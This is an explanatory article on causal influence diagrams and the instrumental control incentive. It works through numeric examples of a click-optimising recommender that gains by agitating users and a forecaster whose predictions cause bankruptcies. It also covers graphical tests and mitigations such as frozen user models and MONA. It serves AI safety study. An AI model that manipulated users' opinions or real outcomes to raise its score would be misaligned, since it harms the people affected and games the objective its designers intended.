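# Causal influence diagrams and instrumental control incentives: which training objectives reward controlling the environment

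## The question and how to read a causal influence diagram

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem that shows what a decision-maker chooses, what its score depends on, and how the world connects the two. AI safety researchers use these diagrams to work out, ideally before they train a system, what behaviour the training will favour. The method comes mainly from Tom Everitt, Ryan Carey and their collaborators, many of them at DeepMind, who published the first papers on it in 2019.

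Developers often score a system on something that sounds harmless, such as whether its answer matches a recorded answer or whether a reviewer likes it, and leave what happens in the world afterwards out of the score. Can such training still reward the system for controlling the world? Sometimes it can, depending on the causal paths from the system's outputs to its score.

### Objectives, policies and instrumental goals

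Training adjusts a system step by step to raise or lower some quantity, called the objective. The objective might be the average error for a program that predicts house prices, or the points won for a program that plays a video game. Training shapes the system's policy, the rule that maps what the system observes to what it does. An optimal policy does as well as possible on the objective, and there may be more than one. When researchers ask what an objective rewards, they are asking about these optimal policies. Whether an actual training run reaches one is a separate and serious question.

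An instrumental goal is worth pursuing only because it helps achieve another goal. A chess player gets no points for taking the opponent's queen, but taking it usually helps them win. Everitt and his co-authors take the idea from Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives* and Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which both argue that very different final goals can lead an AI system to the same intermediate ones.

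Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) give the chess example in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*. They point out that an observer can predict such behaviour, though imperfectly, without knowing how the player works inside, by assuming that the player is smart enough to do what helps it win. The observer does need to know the environment, though. For example, a pilot has reason to climb to a safe altitude, but the safe altitude is different for an aeroplane and a helicopter. Any precise statement about incentives therefore needs a description of what causes what, which the diagram supplies.

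### The recommender example

The standard example, which *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses throughout, is a system that recommends posts to a user. The designers want it to match posts to the user's interests, but they score it on clicks, and the user's views are not part of the objective. They would not want the system to raise its score by making the user's views more extreme, which could work if people with extreme views click more predictably.

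The smallest useful diagram of this has three nodes: the posts shown, the user's opinion after seeing them, and the clicks. One arrow runs from posts to opinion, because what people read can change what they think. Another runs from opinion to clicks, and a third runs directly from posts to clicks, because some posts attract clicks whatever the user's opinion.

The diagram has three kinds of node. A decision node represents a choice the system makes, here which posts to show. A utility node represents the score, here clicks, and if a diagram has several utility nodes, the decision-maker maximises their sum. Every other variable, such as the user's opinion, is a chance node. Published diagrams usually draw decisions as rectangles, utilities as diamonds or octagons, and chance nodes as circles or rounded boxes.

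Everitt and his co-authors also draw a fuller version, in which the recommender knows something about the user beforehand.

| Variable | Kind of node | Arrows into it come from |
|---|---|---|
| Original opinion | Chance | Nothing in the diagram |
| Model of the user's opinion | Chance | Original opinion |
| Posts shown | Decision | Model of the user's opinion |
| Opinion after seeing the posts | Chance | Original opinion, posts shown |
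| Clicks | Utility | Posts shown, opinion after seeing the posts |

The arrow from the model of the user's opinion to the posts is an information link, unlike the other arrows, because it ends at a decision. Information links are often drawn as dotted or dashed lines and show what the system can observe when it chooses. Here the recommender can observe an estimate of the user's opinion, but not the original opinion directly. In the three-node version no arrow enters the posts, so the recommender chooses without observing anything.

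A directed path is a chain of arrows leading forwards from one node to another. In the recommender example, the arrows from posts to later opinion to clicks form a directed path. There is no directed path from the posts to the original opinion, because every route between them goes against at least one arrow. Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain in a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group that information can flow both ways over a causal relationship, while influence only flows forward. For example, wet ground is evidence of rain, but wetting the ground doesn't make it rain. Similarly, the posts on a user's screen may reveal a lot about what that user thought last week, but they can't change it.

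The graph must not contain cycles, but opinions shape clicks, clicks shape the next posts, and those posts shape opinions again. The usual remedy is to give each moment its own node, so that Monday's opinion and Tuesday's opinion are different variables and the loop becomes a chain. The 2021 analysis also covers only diagrams with a single decision, but that decision can be the choice of an entire policy, which then fixes every later action.

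Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a reward signal, can be drawn in the same notation. The simplest case in Everitt, Carey and colleagues' *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* has four nodes. The first state has an information link to the action, the first state and the action both have arrows to the second state, and the second state determines the reward. Such a diagram shows the decisions, the objective, the causal relationships and the limits on what the system knows when it acts.

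### What an arrow means, and what a missing arrow means

In a causal influence diagram, an arrow from A to B means that intervening on A can change B while the other variables in the diagram stay fixed. Intervening on a variable means setting its value from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it.

Hammond, Everitt, Richens and colleagues, in *Causality: A Brief Introduction*, illustrate the idea with a lawn. A sprinkler is on 30% of the time. The next day, the grass is always green if the sprinkler was on, and green 30% of the time if it was off. The grass is therefore green on 51% of days (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3), and someone who sees green grass should raise their estimate that the sprinkler was on from 30% to about 59% (0.3 ÷ 0.51). If a neighbour paints the grass green, the chance that the sprinkler was on stays at 30%, because the paint has broken the usual link between the grass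 and its causes. Turning the sprinkler on does change the grass, so the arrow runs from sprinkler to grass.

Observed frequencies can also rank two actions in the wrong order. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a medical example, shown here with one number filled in. Patients' ages are spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 1. Treatment A cures patients younger than 0.4, and treatment B cures only those younger than 0.3, so A is better. But the doctors give A to patients aged 0.8 and over and B to everyone else. In the clinic's records, nobody on A recovers, while 37.5% of those on B do (0.3 ÷ 0.8). The correct ranking appears only under intervention, where 40% would recover if everyone got A and 30% if everyone got B.

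A recommender's logs have the same weakness. If users who saw political posts hold stronger political views, the posts may have strengthened those views, or the recommender may have shown the posts to people who already held them. The fuller diagram includes both possibilities. In it, the original opinion affects the later opinion directly and also affects which posts appear, through the model of the user.

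Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than drawing one. An arrow from opinion to clicks means only that opinion may affect clicks, while omitting it means that opinion has no direct effect on them. Shachter, in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, makes the equivalent point about probability diagrams and gives an example of a false assumption of this kind. For years, the accepted model of competitive bidding for contracts assumed that once a company knew its own bid, it could learn nothing more about the contract's value from its rivals' bids. This was wrong, because a company that outbids everyone else has probably overestimated the value. The assumption cost oil companies many extra millions of dollars on Gulf Coast leases before analysts caught it in 1971. It was buried in the mathematics and would have been much easier to see in a graph.

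An analyst studying incentives may worry about an influence that does not exist if the diagram has an extra arrow, but may overlook a way for the system to raise its score if an arrow is missing.

Data on the system's behaviour will not always expose the omission, either. Suppose the posts alone determined the user's opinion. A modeller could then write clicks as a function of posts only, delete the arrow from opinion to clicks, and still predict every frequency correctly under every policy the recommender might follow. The shortened diagram would still be wrong, because the clicks would change if a friend talked the user into a different opinion. Everitt and colleagues include an abstract pair of diagrams like this in an appendix to the 2021 paper. Both versions pass the weaker tests of causality in the older literature on influence diagrams, but only the complete one gives the right incentives.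 This is why they require every arrow to be causal.

Before drawing a diagram, an analyst has to decide what counts as a variable, which can be difficult. In the discussion below Hammond and colleagues' post, one commenter describes a sprinkler that should run only when there is a violet cube on the lawn. The owner puts out a cube painted in a fine mix of red and blue, which looks violet to a person but not to the sensor, and the grass dies. The commenter objects that causal claims depend on who is dividing the world into variables. A respondent from the group's side largely agrees, saying that the variables set the frame of reference and that each needs a well-defined way to measure it and to set it. The respondent adds that ordinary language has the same problem. Clicks are easy to measure and set, but a user's opinion is harder, and drawing it as a single node is already a substantial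 simplification.

### From the diagram to a model

A diagram can show that posts may affect opinion, but not how much or in which direction they would shift it. Everitt, Carey and their co-authors make calculations possible with a structural causal influence model, which consists of the diagram, a background noise term for each node, a function for every node except the decision, and a probability distribution over the noise.

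For the three-node recommender, with D for the posts, O for the opinion and U for the clicks, the functions are

O = f_O(D, ε_O)

U = f_U(D, O, ε_U)

The noise term ε_O stands for everything else that affects the user's opinion, such as a conversation at work or a bad night's sleep, and ε_U does the same for clicks. Once the noise is fixed, the functions determine the rest exactly. The noise terms must be independent of one another, so if an outside event such as an election affects both opinions and clicks, the modeller has to give it its own node.

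The decision has no function because the aim is to find one. A policy is a function that takes the values supplied by the information links, plus a noise term that allows for random choice, and returns a decision. Adding a policy turns the model into an ordinary structural causal model, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed for reasoning about cause and effect. Each policy then has an expected score, the average of U over the noise, and the optimal policies are those with the highest expected score. An intervention that sets the user's opinion to some value o, written do(O = o), replaces f_O with the constant o and leaves the other functions unchanged.

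We separate functions from noise so that we can ask what would have happened to the same person in the same circumstances. In a variant of the lawn example from Hammond and colleagues, the sprinkler runs exactly when it is not raining, and the grass turns green only if it rains or the sprinkler runs. If the sprinkler runs one day and the lawn turns green, we can ask whether it would have turned green with the sprinkler off. The sprinkler was on, so it was not raining, and in the same weather without the sprinkler, the lawn would not have turned green. Probabilities alone would not settle this. The formal definition of an instrumental control incentive relies on the same type of question. It asks whether the score would differ if the user's opinion were what other posts would have made it, with everything else unchanged.

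Such functions are hard to specify in practice, as Hammond and colleagues acknowledge, and few developers could write down f_O for real users. The diagram is useful because some conclusions hold whatever the functions are. For example, if no directed path leads from the posts to a variable, the posts cannot affect it under any functions consistent with the diagram.

### From advising a decision-maker to predicting one

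Influence diagrams were developed to help people make decisions. According to *Comment on influence diagram retrospective* (2006), analysts first used them in 1973 to model political conflicts in the Persian Gulf and to estimate the value of information gathered by the US Defense Intelligence Agency. The conventional tool, a decision tree, needs a separate branch for every sequence of events, and there were far too many possible sequences in the region. *Influence Diagram Retrospective* (Howard and Matheson, 2005) dates the invention to the mid-1970s and also presents it as a replacement for awkward manipulations of trees. Ronald Howard and James Matheson were leading figures in decision analysis, the discipline of helping clients choose well under uncertainty, and their 1984 account of influence diagrams became a standard reference.

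The diagrams had less effect on computer science. Pearl (2005), in *Influence Diagrams*, attributes this to the original version's lack of formal foundations. He says researchers in automated reasoning turned instead to Bayesian networks, which are graphs of probabilistic dependence without decision or utility nodes. Pearl's later work on causality defined the arrows in such graphs in terms of interventions.

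Everitt and his collaborators combined the two traditions. In Howard's tradition, an analyst draws the diagram to help a decision-maker choose. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) instead uses it to work out, from outside, what a system that optimises its objective would have an incentive to observe and to influence. Developers of machine learning systems are unusually well placed to do this because they choose the objective and the inputs themselves, whereas outsiders may never learn what a university's admissions office is really trying to achieve.

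The framework remains in use. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) relies on it to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), which proposes adding incentives to AI agents while they run, calls the earlier work descriptive because it takes a causal graph as given and derives what the agent has an incentive to do.

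## The instrumental control incentive and its graphical test

A lecturer is deciding whether to put a lecture online. This will probably reduce attendance, which may lower test results, but students could also rewatch the lecture, which may raise them. To isolate the effect of attendance, Carey and colleagues consider a hypothetical case in which the lecture stays offline but attendance is what it would have been if the lecture had gone online. Since only attendance differs from the ordinary offline case, any difference in test results must come through attendance.

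A quantity like this is a nested counterfactual because it places one hypothetical (attendance if the lecture were online) inside another (test results given that attendance). The definition of an instrumental control incentive compares a nested counterfactual with the score the system would otherwise be expected to get.

### The definition

In 2021 Everitt and colleagues defined the incentive for models with a single decision D. There is an instrumental control incentive on a variable X, in a decision context pa^D, if every optimal policy π* satisfies

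E_π*[U_{X_d} | pa^D] ≠ E_π*[U | pa^D]

The symbols have these meanings:

- U is the total score, the sum of all the utility nodes.
- E_π* is the average over the background noise when the system follows the optimal policy π*.
- pa^D is what the system observes when it decides, meaning a particular set of values arriving through the information links. The vertical bar restricts the average to cases where the system observes those values.
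- d is an alternative decision, and X_d is the value X would take if the decision were d and the noise stayed the same.
- U_{X_d} is the score when X takes the value X_d while the decision itself stays as the policy chose it.

Everitt and colleagues do not specify which d they mean. The 2020 version by Carey and colleagues requires that, for every optimal policy, the two averages differ for at least one alternative decision d in at least one context that occurs with positive probability.

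For a given setting of the noise, we can compute U_{X_d} in three steps:

1. Let the policy choose its decision.
2. Switch the decision to d and recompute X, keeping the noise the same.
3. Switch the decision back, but keep the new value of X, and recompute everything downstream of X, including the score.

Statisticians call the difference between this score and the original one, averaged over the noise, a natural indirect effect. It measures how much of a cause's effect occurs through one intermediate variable. Medical researchers might use it to estimate how much of a drug's benefit comes from lowering blood pressure. An instrumental control incentive exists on X if, under every optimal policy, some change of decision has a nonzero natural indirect effect on the score through X.

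### The recommender with numbers

Suppose the recommender can show either a plain post or an inflammatory one, and the user is either calm or agitated. The probability of a click depends on both the post and the user's state.

| | Calm user | Agitated user |
|---|---|---|
| Plain post | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Inflaming post | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Users start out calm, and only inflaming posts agitate them. A plain post therefore earns 0.5 and an inflaming post earns 0.8, so the optimal policy is to inflame.

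To test for an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion, we take the plain post as the alternative decision d. The user would have stayed calm under a plain post, so we keep the inflaming post on the screen but set the user's opinion to calm. The click rate falls from 0.8 to 0.4, which shows that the incentive exists.

Replacing a plain post with an inflaming one loses 0.1 if the user stays calm (0.5 to 0.4), but agitating the user adds 0.4 (0.4 to 0.8), for a net gain of 0.3. Without its effect on opinion, the inflaming post would be the worse choice.

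If opinions responded to posts only some of the time, we would average over the possible opinions. For example, if plain posts left 90% of users calm and agitated the other 10%, the nested score would be 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.44. We can average this way because the noise terms are independent, so whatever else influences the user's opinion does not separately influence the click.

The incentive can depend on the decision context when the recommender observes something about the user. Suppose it observes whether a user is already agitated, and agitated users stay agitated whatever they read. For them, a plain post and an inflaming post lead to the same opinion, so the two averages are equal and there is no incentive in that context. The incentive remains when the user is calm.

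### What the definition does and does not capture

The inequality only requires the two averages to differ, in either direction, so a control incentive does not imply that the system will push the variable somewhere harmful. Suppose that an agitated user clicks on inflaming posts at a rate of 0.45 instead of 0.8. The optimal policy is now to show plain posts, which earn 0.5 and leave everyone calm. But an incentive on opinion still exists, because a plain post would earn 0.6 if the user were as agitated as an inflaming post would have made them.

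In the doctoral thesis *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) separates such cases with a notion of intent that compares the optimal policy with a particular worse one. There is "subtractive" intent to influence a variable if the optimal policy would do no better than the worse policy once it lost its influence on that variable. With the original click rates, the inflaming policy falls to 0.4 without agitation, below the 0.5 that plain posts earn, so the recommender has subtractive intent to influence opinion. With the rate of 0.45, the plain policy would lose nothing, so there is no such intent.

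Earlier work by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, and by Ward and colleagues, takes the opposite approach, which Carey calls "additive" intent. This approach tests whether the worse policy would do as well as the better one if it had the better policy's influence on the variable. Even with the original rates, plain posts shown to agitated users earn only 0.6, less than 0.8. The recommender therefore has no additive intent to influence opinion, although agitation is the only reason that inflaming posts do better. Reasonable definitions of intent can thus give different results for the same simple system.

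The requirement that *every* optimal policy satisfy the inequality matters when policies tie. Suppose that every combination earns 0.5 except an inflaming post shown to a calm user, which earns 0.4. Plain and inflaming posts then both earn 0.5, so both policies are optimal. Under the plain policy, opinion makes no difference to clicks, so the inequality fails and there is no incentive on opinion. Yet the other optimal policy agitates every user, and the objective does not penalize this.

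### Removing the incentive with a frozen model

The recommender's incentive depends on two links: posts affect opinions, and opinions affect the score. Designers can do little about the first link, as Carey and colleagues point out, but they choose the score. In 2021 Everitt and colleagues proposed scoring the recommender on the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, instead of on actual clicks.

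Suppose this model describes the calm user and the designers freeze it, so that it does not change when the user does. It then predicts a click rate of 0.5 for plain posts and 0.4 for inflaming posts, so the recommender shows plain posts. The score stays at 0.5 whether we hold the user's opinion at calm or at agitated, so the incentive on opinion is gone. The recommender still has an incentive to influence predicted clicks, and therefore to show posts that the calm user would like. The drawback is a lower click rate, since inflaming posts would have earned 0.8. Posts may still change users' opinions, but the recommender no longer gains from it.

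The frozen model has to represent users as they are before the recommender influences them. Suppose the designers train it on logs from the old recommender, where everyone who saw an inflaming post became agitated. The model will learn that inflaming posts earn 0.8. The new recommender will then choose inflaming posts and agitate its users, even though their actual opinions have no effect on its score.

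Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would receive if the user saw it on its own. Carey and colleagues suggest collecting data by showing each user only one post. These measures work if agitation builds up over a series of posts. They would fail in the example above, where a single inflaming post agitates the user before the click, because the click rate in the single-post data would also be 0.8. Carey and colleagues warn more generally that the absence of an incentive on one variable has little practical value if another variable is a proxy for it.

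### The graphical test

Checking the definition directly requires the functions in the model, which developers rarely know, but the graphical test requires only the diagram. A diagram "admits" an incentive if at least one model with that diagram has it. Everitt and colleagues proved that a single-decision diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through X.

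In the lecture example, attendance and test results both lie on a path from the lecturer's decision to the score. Student illness affects attendance, but the lecturer cannot influence it, so it fails the graphical test. Reviews of the lecturer's latest research paper also fail, since the lecture doesn't affect them and they don't affect test results.

In the fuller diagram of the recommender, only clicks and the user's later opinion pass the test. The user's original opinion and the recommender's model of it both affect the score, but no arrow leads to them from the posts. After the designers switch to a frozen model, the path runs directly from posts to predicted clicks, and the later opinion no longer has a path to the score.

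#### Why a missing path rules the incentive out

If no directed path runs from the decision D through X to a utility node, then either there is no directed path from D to X or there is none from X to a utility node. If both existed, joining them would give a directed path from D through X to a utility node.

In the first case, there is no directed path from D to X, so X does not depend on D, either directly or through other variables. Changing the decision to d with the same noise therefore leaves X unchanged, so X_d = X. Setting X to X_d then leaves the score unchanged.

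In the other case, there is no directed path from X to any utility node, so we can set X to any value, including X_d, without changing the score.

In both cases U_{X_d} = U for every setting of the noise, so the averages are equal and there is no incentive. This is the soundness half of the theorem. It holds for any functions consistent with the diagram, and for any policy, since the argument doesn't assume the policy is optimal. If the diagram is correct, even a badly trained recommender cannot change its score through a variable that fails the test.

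#### What completeness adds

A test that flagged every variable in every diagram would be sound, because it would never wrongly clear one, but it would be useless. Completeness guarantees that the test flags a variable only if some model with that diagram has an instrumental control incentive on it.

The proof builds such a model from a path that runs from D through X to a utility node. D is either 0 or 1, every later variable on the path copies the one before it, and every variable off the path is 0. The score then equals D, so the only optimal policy is to choose 1, which gives a score of 1. If we instead set X to the value it would have had under the decision 0, every later variable on the path is also 0, and so is the score. The two scores differ, so the incentive exists.

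Therefore, no test that uses only the arrows could clear more variables than this one. To clear a variable that this test flags, an analyst needs to know something about the functions.

### Why the test cannot prove an incentive present

The copying model shows that an incentive is possible, but the real system may not have one. For example, suppose plain posts earn 0.5 and inflaming posts earn 0.4, whether the user is calm or agitated. An analyst who didn't know this would reasonably draw an arrow from opinion to clicks, and the test would flag opinion. But there is no incentive, because agitation doesn't affect the score.

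Carey says it is an open question how often flagged variables have a real incentive. A related result is that variables a diagram allows to be statistically dependent are dependent in almost every model. Carey suggests that a similar argument might work for incentives.

The test also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is. It returns the same answer whether agitation adds 0.4 to the click rate or 0.001. With a full model, we could compare the sizes of the indirect effects, but the diagram doesn't contain that information. Carey concludes that the test is most useful when experts know what affects what but not by how much. If they know less than that, they cannot draw the diagram, and if they have abundant experimental data, they may be able to measure the system's behaviour directly instead.

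Checking one variable at a time can miss an incentive when either of two variables is enough to produce the score. Suppose that a user will click if either they or their friends are agitated, and that an inflaming post agitates them all. Holding only the user's opinion at calm does not change the score, because the friends are still agitated, and the reverse is also true. Neither variable has an instrumental control incentive by itself, but the pair does, since holding both at calm would lower the score. Carey's thesis extends the definition to sets of variables, and the matching test flags a set if any member lies on a path from the decision to the score. In this example, the graphical test would flag each opinion even if applied to one variable at a time.

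### Value of control

The group's first definition was broader. In 2019 Everitt and colleagues said that a system has an "intervention incentive" on X if it could achieve a higher score by choosing how X behaves as well as making its own decision. Decision analysts call this positive value of control, and the 2021 paper returned to that name. In symbols, X has positive value of control if

max_π E_π[U] < max_{π, g^X} E_π[U_{g^X}]

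The left side is the best score the system can reach through its decision. The right side is the best score it can reach if it can also replace the function that determines X with any new function g^X that has the same inputs.

This definition includes variables that the system cannot influence. A chess program would always benefit from its opponent's immediate resignation, so it has an intervention incentive on resignation even if no move could bring it about. Carey and colleagues introduced the newer definition for this reason. If a program cannot make its opponent resign, the value of a resignation does not help explain its moves.

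The graphical test for value of control requires a directed path from X to a utility node but, unlike the test for an instrumental control incentive, not one from the decision to X. The analyst first deletes information links from any observations that cannot help the decision, then looks for the path. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat, based on a step count and an estimate of walking distance that depends only on the step count. Making the step count more accurate would improve the recommendations, so the step count has value of control. Improving the distance estimate would not, because the estimate adds no information to the step count.

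Any variable that passes the graphical test for an instrumental control incentive also passes the graphical test for value of control. In a particular model, however, a variable can have the incentive without having value of control, and the recommender is an example. Using posts alone, it can already agitate users enough to score 0.8, the highest rate in the table. Setting the user's opinion directly would not raise that score, so the value of controlling opinion is zero.

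Informal summaries sometimes blur this distinction. For example, *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes an instrumental control incentive as present if an agent could achieve higher utility by controlling the variable directly. That definition is closer to value of control and would miss the recommender's incentive on opinion.

Value of control is still useful when the diagram may be wrong. If a variable has value of control but appears to be out of the system's reach, Everitt and colleagues (2019) advise remembering that the diagram only approximates reality. The system might find a way to influence the variable that the diagram omits, so the variable may need protecting.

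### Systems that make several decisions

A recommender that runs all week makes many decisions, but the definition covers only one. Analysts can get around this in two ways.

One option is to treat the choice of policy as the only decision, so that each later action becomes a chance node that depends on the policy and the current state. This suits questions about the week as a whole. If the policy can affect an opinion, and that opinion affects a click later in the week, then the opinion lies on a path from the policy to the score.

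The other option is to analyse one action at a time and fix the rules for all the others. Monday's choice of posts is then the decision, and the recommender that will run on Tuesday is part of the environment. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) gives an economic example that shows why this can be harmless. A consumer lives for two periods and chooses how much to spend in each. Whatever they saved in the first period, the best choice in the second is to spend everything that is left. Once we fill in that rule, only the first choice remains to be analysed.

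But the answer can depend on which rules we fill in. Carey illustrates this with a lock that opens only if two digits, chosen one after the other, are both 9. If the first digit is 9, the second determines whether the lock opens, so there is an incentive to control it. If the first digit is 8, the lock stays shut whatever the second digit is.

Carey therefore distinguishes four versions of an incentive at a given decision. From strongest to weakest, it may exist

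- under every policy for the other decisions,
- under every optimal policy,
- under at least one optimal policy, or
- under at least one policy of any kind.

Each version implies the ones below it. The lock has the second version but not the first.

Carey then proves that the single-decision test can rule out all four versions of the incentive at once. The analyst turns every other decision into a chance node and looks for a path from the remaining decision through the variable to a utility node. If there is no such path, none of the versions exists at that decision. Finding a path does not show which versions exist, if any.

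Farquhar and colleagues apply the same approach to reinforcement learning over many steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that follow it. Their method, MONA, instead credits an action with its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later. They state that an ordinary agent has a control incentive on its current and future states and rewards, whereas a MONA agent has one only on the current state and the two parts of the current reward. The diagrams prove only that a MONA agent has no control incentive on later states and rewards. The other incentives are possible under the diagrams but not proven.

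Benthall and Lujan extend the underlying models by adding limits on what each decision can be, letting analysts join small models into larger ones, and defining a version in which the same decision problem repeats over time. Their listed contributions concern what these models can represent and how efficiently analysts can solve them, and do not include a graphical test for control incentives.

### The objective diagram and the environment diagram

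So far, one diagram per system has been enough, but in practice two are useful. The environment diagram shows how the system's outputs affect the world. The objective diagram is the one in which the trained policy is optimal, and it contains only the causal paths that training gives credit for. Analysts should read incentives from the objective diagram.

An agent trained with MONA and one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning can act in the same world, where each action changes the next state and the next state affects later rewards. Their environment diagrams are then identical. But ordinary training gives an action credit for those later rewards and MONA does not, so the objective diagrams differ, and so do the incentives. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) goes further by leaving chosen effects of an action out of the objective, even though they still happen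 in the world.

Confusing the environment diagram with the objective diagram can lead to two kinds of mistake. In the environment diagram of the recommender with the frozen model, posts still affect opinions and opinions still affect real clicks. An analyst who treated real clicks as the score would find an incentive on opinion that the training does not create. Another analyst, seeing no path through opinion in the objective diagram, might wrongly conclude that the posts cannot change anyone's mind.

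Drawing the objective diagram can be difficult, because the score may itself come from earlier training. Carey gives a Q-learning example, credited to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. A Q-learning program estimates the reward that each decision will lead to and picks the decision with the highest estimate. If an analyst draws the real reward as the score, the decision affects it by changing the next state, so the test flags the next state. If the analyst draws the program's estimate as the score, the test does not flag the next state, because the estimate depends only on the current state and the decision. The program is the same in both cases, and Carey warns that the program's influence on the next state may still be finely tuned to the objective.

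The choice between the drawings depends on where the estimate came from. The program learned it from real rewards, which depended on the next state, so training gave credit for effects that passed through the next state, and the first drawing is the objective diagram. The same reasoning applies to the click model trained on the old recommender's logs, because its score of 0.8 for inflaming posts already included the effect of agitation. To draw the objective diagram correctly, an analyst needs to know how the developers produced the score, what data they used, and which variables the score depends on when the system runs.

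## Supervised learning with fixed labels, and predictions that change what they predict

In supervised learning, developers show a system many examples together with the correct answers, called labels, and adjust it until its answers match. Such systems caption photographs, translate text and estimate whether a borrower will default. The score measures only how well the answers match the labels. Whether a system could gain by influencing the world therefore depends on whether its answer can affect the label.

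### The diagram for fixed labels

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, drew diagrams for many existing and proposed ways of building AI systems. Their diagram of supervised learning has four nodes:

- the question, meaning the input, such as a photograph
- the answer, which is the decision
- the state, which holds the label
- the reward, which is the score

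An information link runs from the question to the answer, and arrows run from both the answer and the label to the score. The question and the label are also related. If the question is a photograph, for example, both depend on what was in front of the camera. But no arrow runs from the answer to the label.

With fixed labels, the only directed path from the system's answer goes straight to its score, so the graphical test rules out an instrumental control incentive on any other variable, including the label. The label may still have value of control, because a system that could rewrite labels might score better.

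Automated theorem proving has the same structure. A program can check each proposed proof, and the result of the check doesn't depend on what anyone does after reading the proof.

Leaving out the arrow from answer to label assumes that the system's answers don't affect the labels developers collect. This holds when annotators label photographs without seeing the system's answers, or when the labels come from old records. If annotators correct the system's drafts, a plausible draft may sway them, and the diagram needs the arrow.

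### Acting "as if" the answer had no effect

Suppose developers train a system to predict share prices from ten years of market data. Its predictions can't change past prices, so the diagram is correct during training, but they can change future prices once traders start reading them. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues state that the deployed system still acts "as if" its prediction did not affect the label, whether or not it does.

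This holds only if the training labels were independent of the answers and the developers stop training on new data, which may carry the effects of the answers. The system must also continue to behave as its training objective rewarded. Everitt and his co-authors acknowledge that a frozen system receives no reward after deployment, and they call its utility then "a kind of fiction". They justify the fiction with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which treats a system as an agent with goals whenever doing so predicts its behaviour well. The "as if" claim is therefore a prediction about how systems generalise, and the graphical theorem does not prove it.

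*Underspecification of Oracle AI* explains why the prediction could fail. An oracle, in this literature, is an AI system that only answers questions. Many policies minimise the error on a historical data set. One might predict what would happen if its prediction had no influence, while another might predict what will happen given that influence. If no prediction in the data set influenced anything, the two policies give identical answers on it, so the training data cannot distinguish them.

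*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists this as one of four ways a system could come to exploit its influence even if developers never train it on the effects of its predictions. A second is that the model might search over possible predictions and choose the one with the best expected score. The other two are selection pressures outside ordinary training, such as competition between models on long-run results, and development methods that do not use gradient descent, the usual method of training a model in small corrective steps.

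### When the answer affects the outcome

If the developers collect labels after people have acted on the answers, the diagram gains an arrow from the answer to the world state. This arrow creates a second path to the score, answer → world state → score. The test flags the world state because it lies on this path.

Everitt and colleagues, in their first paper on incentives, describe a respected system that predicts a company will go bankrupt within a week. Investors lose confidence, the company fails, and the system earns full reward for a correct answer. A prediction can also undermine itself. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) points out that an epidemic forecast may prompt public health measures that stop the disease, so the forecast looks wrong in hindsight. A system scored on accuracy would lose points for such a warning, even though people may have wanted the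 forecast so they could prevent the epidemic.

### A bankruptcy forecast with numbers

Suppose a forecaster publishes the probability f that a certain kind of company will go bankrupt within a year. Lenders and customers react, so the true probability p depends on the forecast:

p = 0.2 + 0.6f

A forecast of 0 leaves the risk at 20%, while a forecast of 1 raises it to 80%. The forecaster's score is the squared error, which is (1 − f)² if the company fails and f² if it survives. Lower is better. The expected error is

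p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p − 2pf + f²

Substituting p = 0.2 + 0.6f gives

0.2 + 0.6f − 0.4f − 1.2f² + f² = 0.20 + 0.20f − 0.20f²

| Forecast f | True probability p | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.200 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.232 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.232 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.200 |

The developers could use this score in two ways.

**Retraining on observed outcomes.** The developers start with records from before anyone published forecasts, when 20% of companies failed. Their first forecast is therefore 0.2, and publishing it raises the failure rate to 0.32. They retrain on the new outcomes and publish 0.32, which raises the rate to 0.392. Each round closes 40% of the remaining gap to 0.5. At 0.5 the forecast equals the failure rate it produces, so retraining no longer changes it, but the expected error is 0.25, the highest in the table.

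**Optimising realised error.** If the developers instead try out different forecasts, measure the error each one produces, and keep the best, they end up at f = 0 or f = 1, with an error of 0.20. If they adjust the forecast in small steps, it moves towards 0 when it starts below 0.5 and towards 1 when it starts above 0.5.

Writing the same error as (f − p)² + p(1 − p) shows why extreme forecasts have the lowest error. The first term measures how far the forecast is from the true probability. The second measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and it is largest when p is 0.5. Ordinarily a forecaster can reduce only the first term. Here the forecast also changes p, so moving it from 0.5 to 1 raises the first term from 0 to 0.04 but cuts the second from 0.25 to 0.16. The total error falls from 0.25 to 0.20 because the outcome has become easier to predict, even though the forecast is now further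 from the true probability.

Optimising realised error creates an instrumental control incentive under the formal definition. If the forecast is 1, which is optimal, but the company fares as it would have under a forecast of 0, it fails only 20% of the time and the expected error rises from 0.20 to 0.80. The error rises by the same amount if the forecast is 0, which is also optimal, but the company fares as it would have under a forecast of 1. The incentive therefore holds under every optimal policy.

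The score is also the same whether 20% or 80% of companies fail. If the influence were slightly stronger, with p = 0.2 + 0.65f, a forecast of 1 would have an error of 0.15 and would be the only optimal choice. Optimising accuracy would then cause 85% of the companies to fail.

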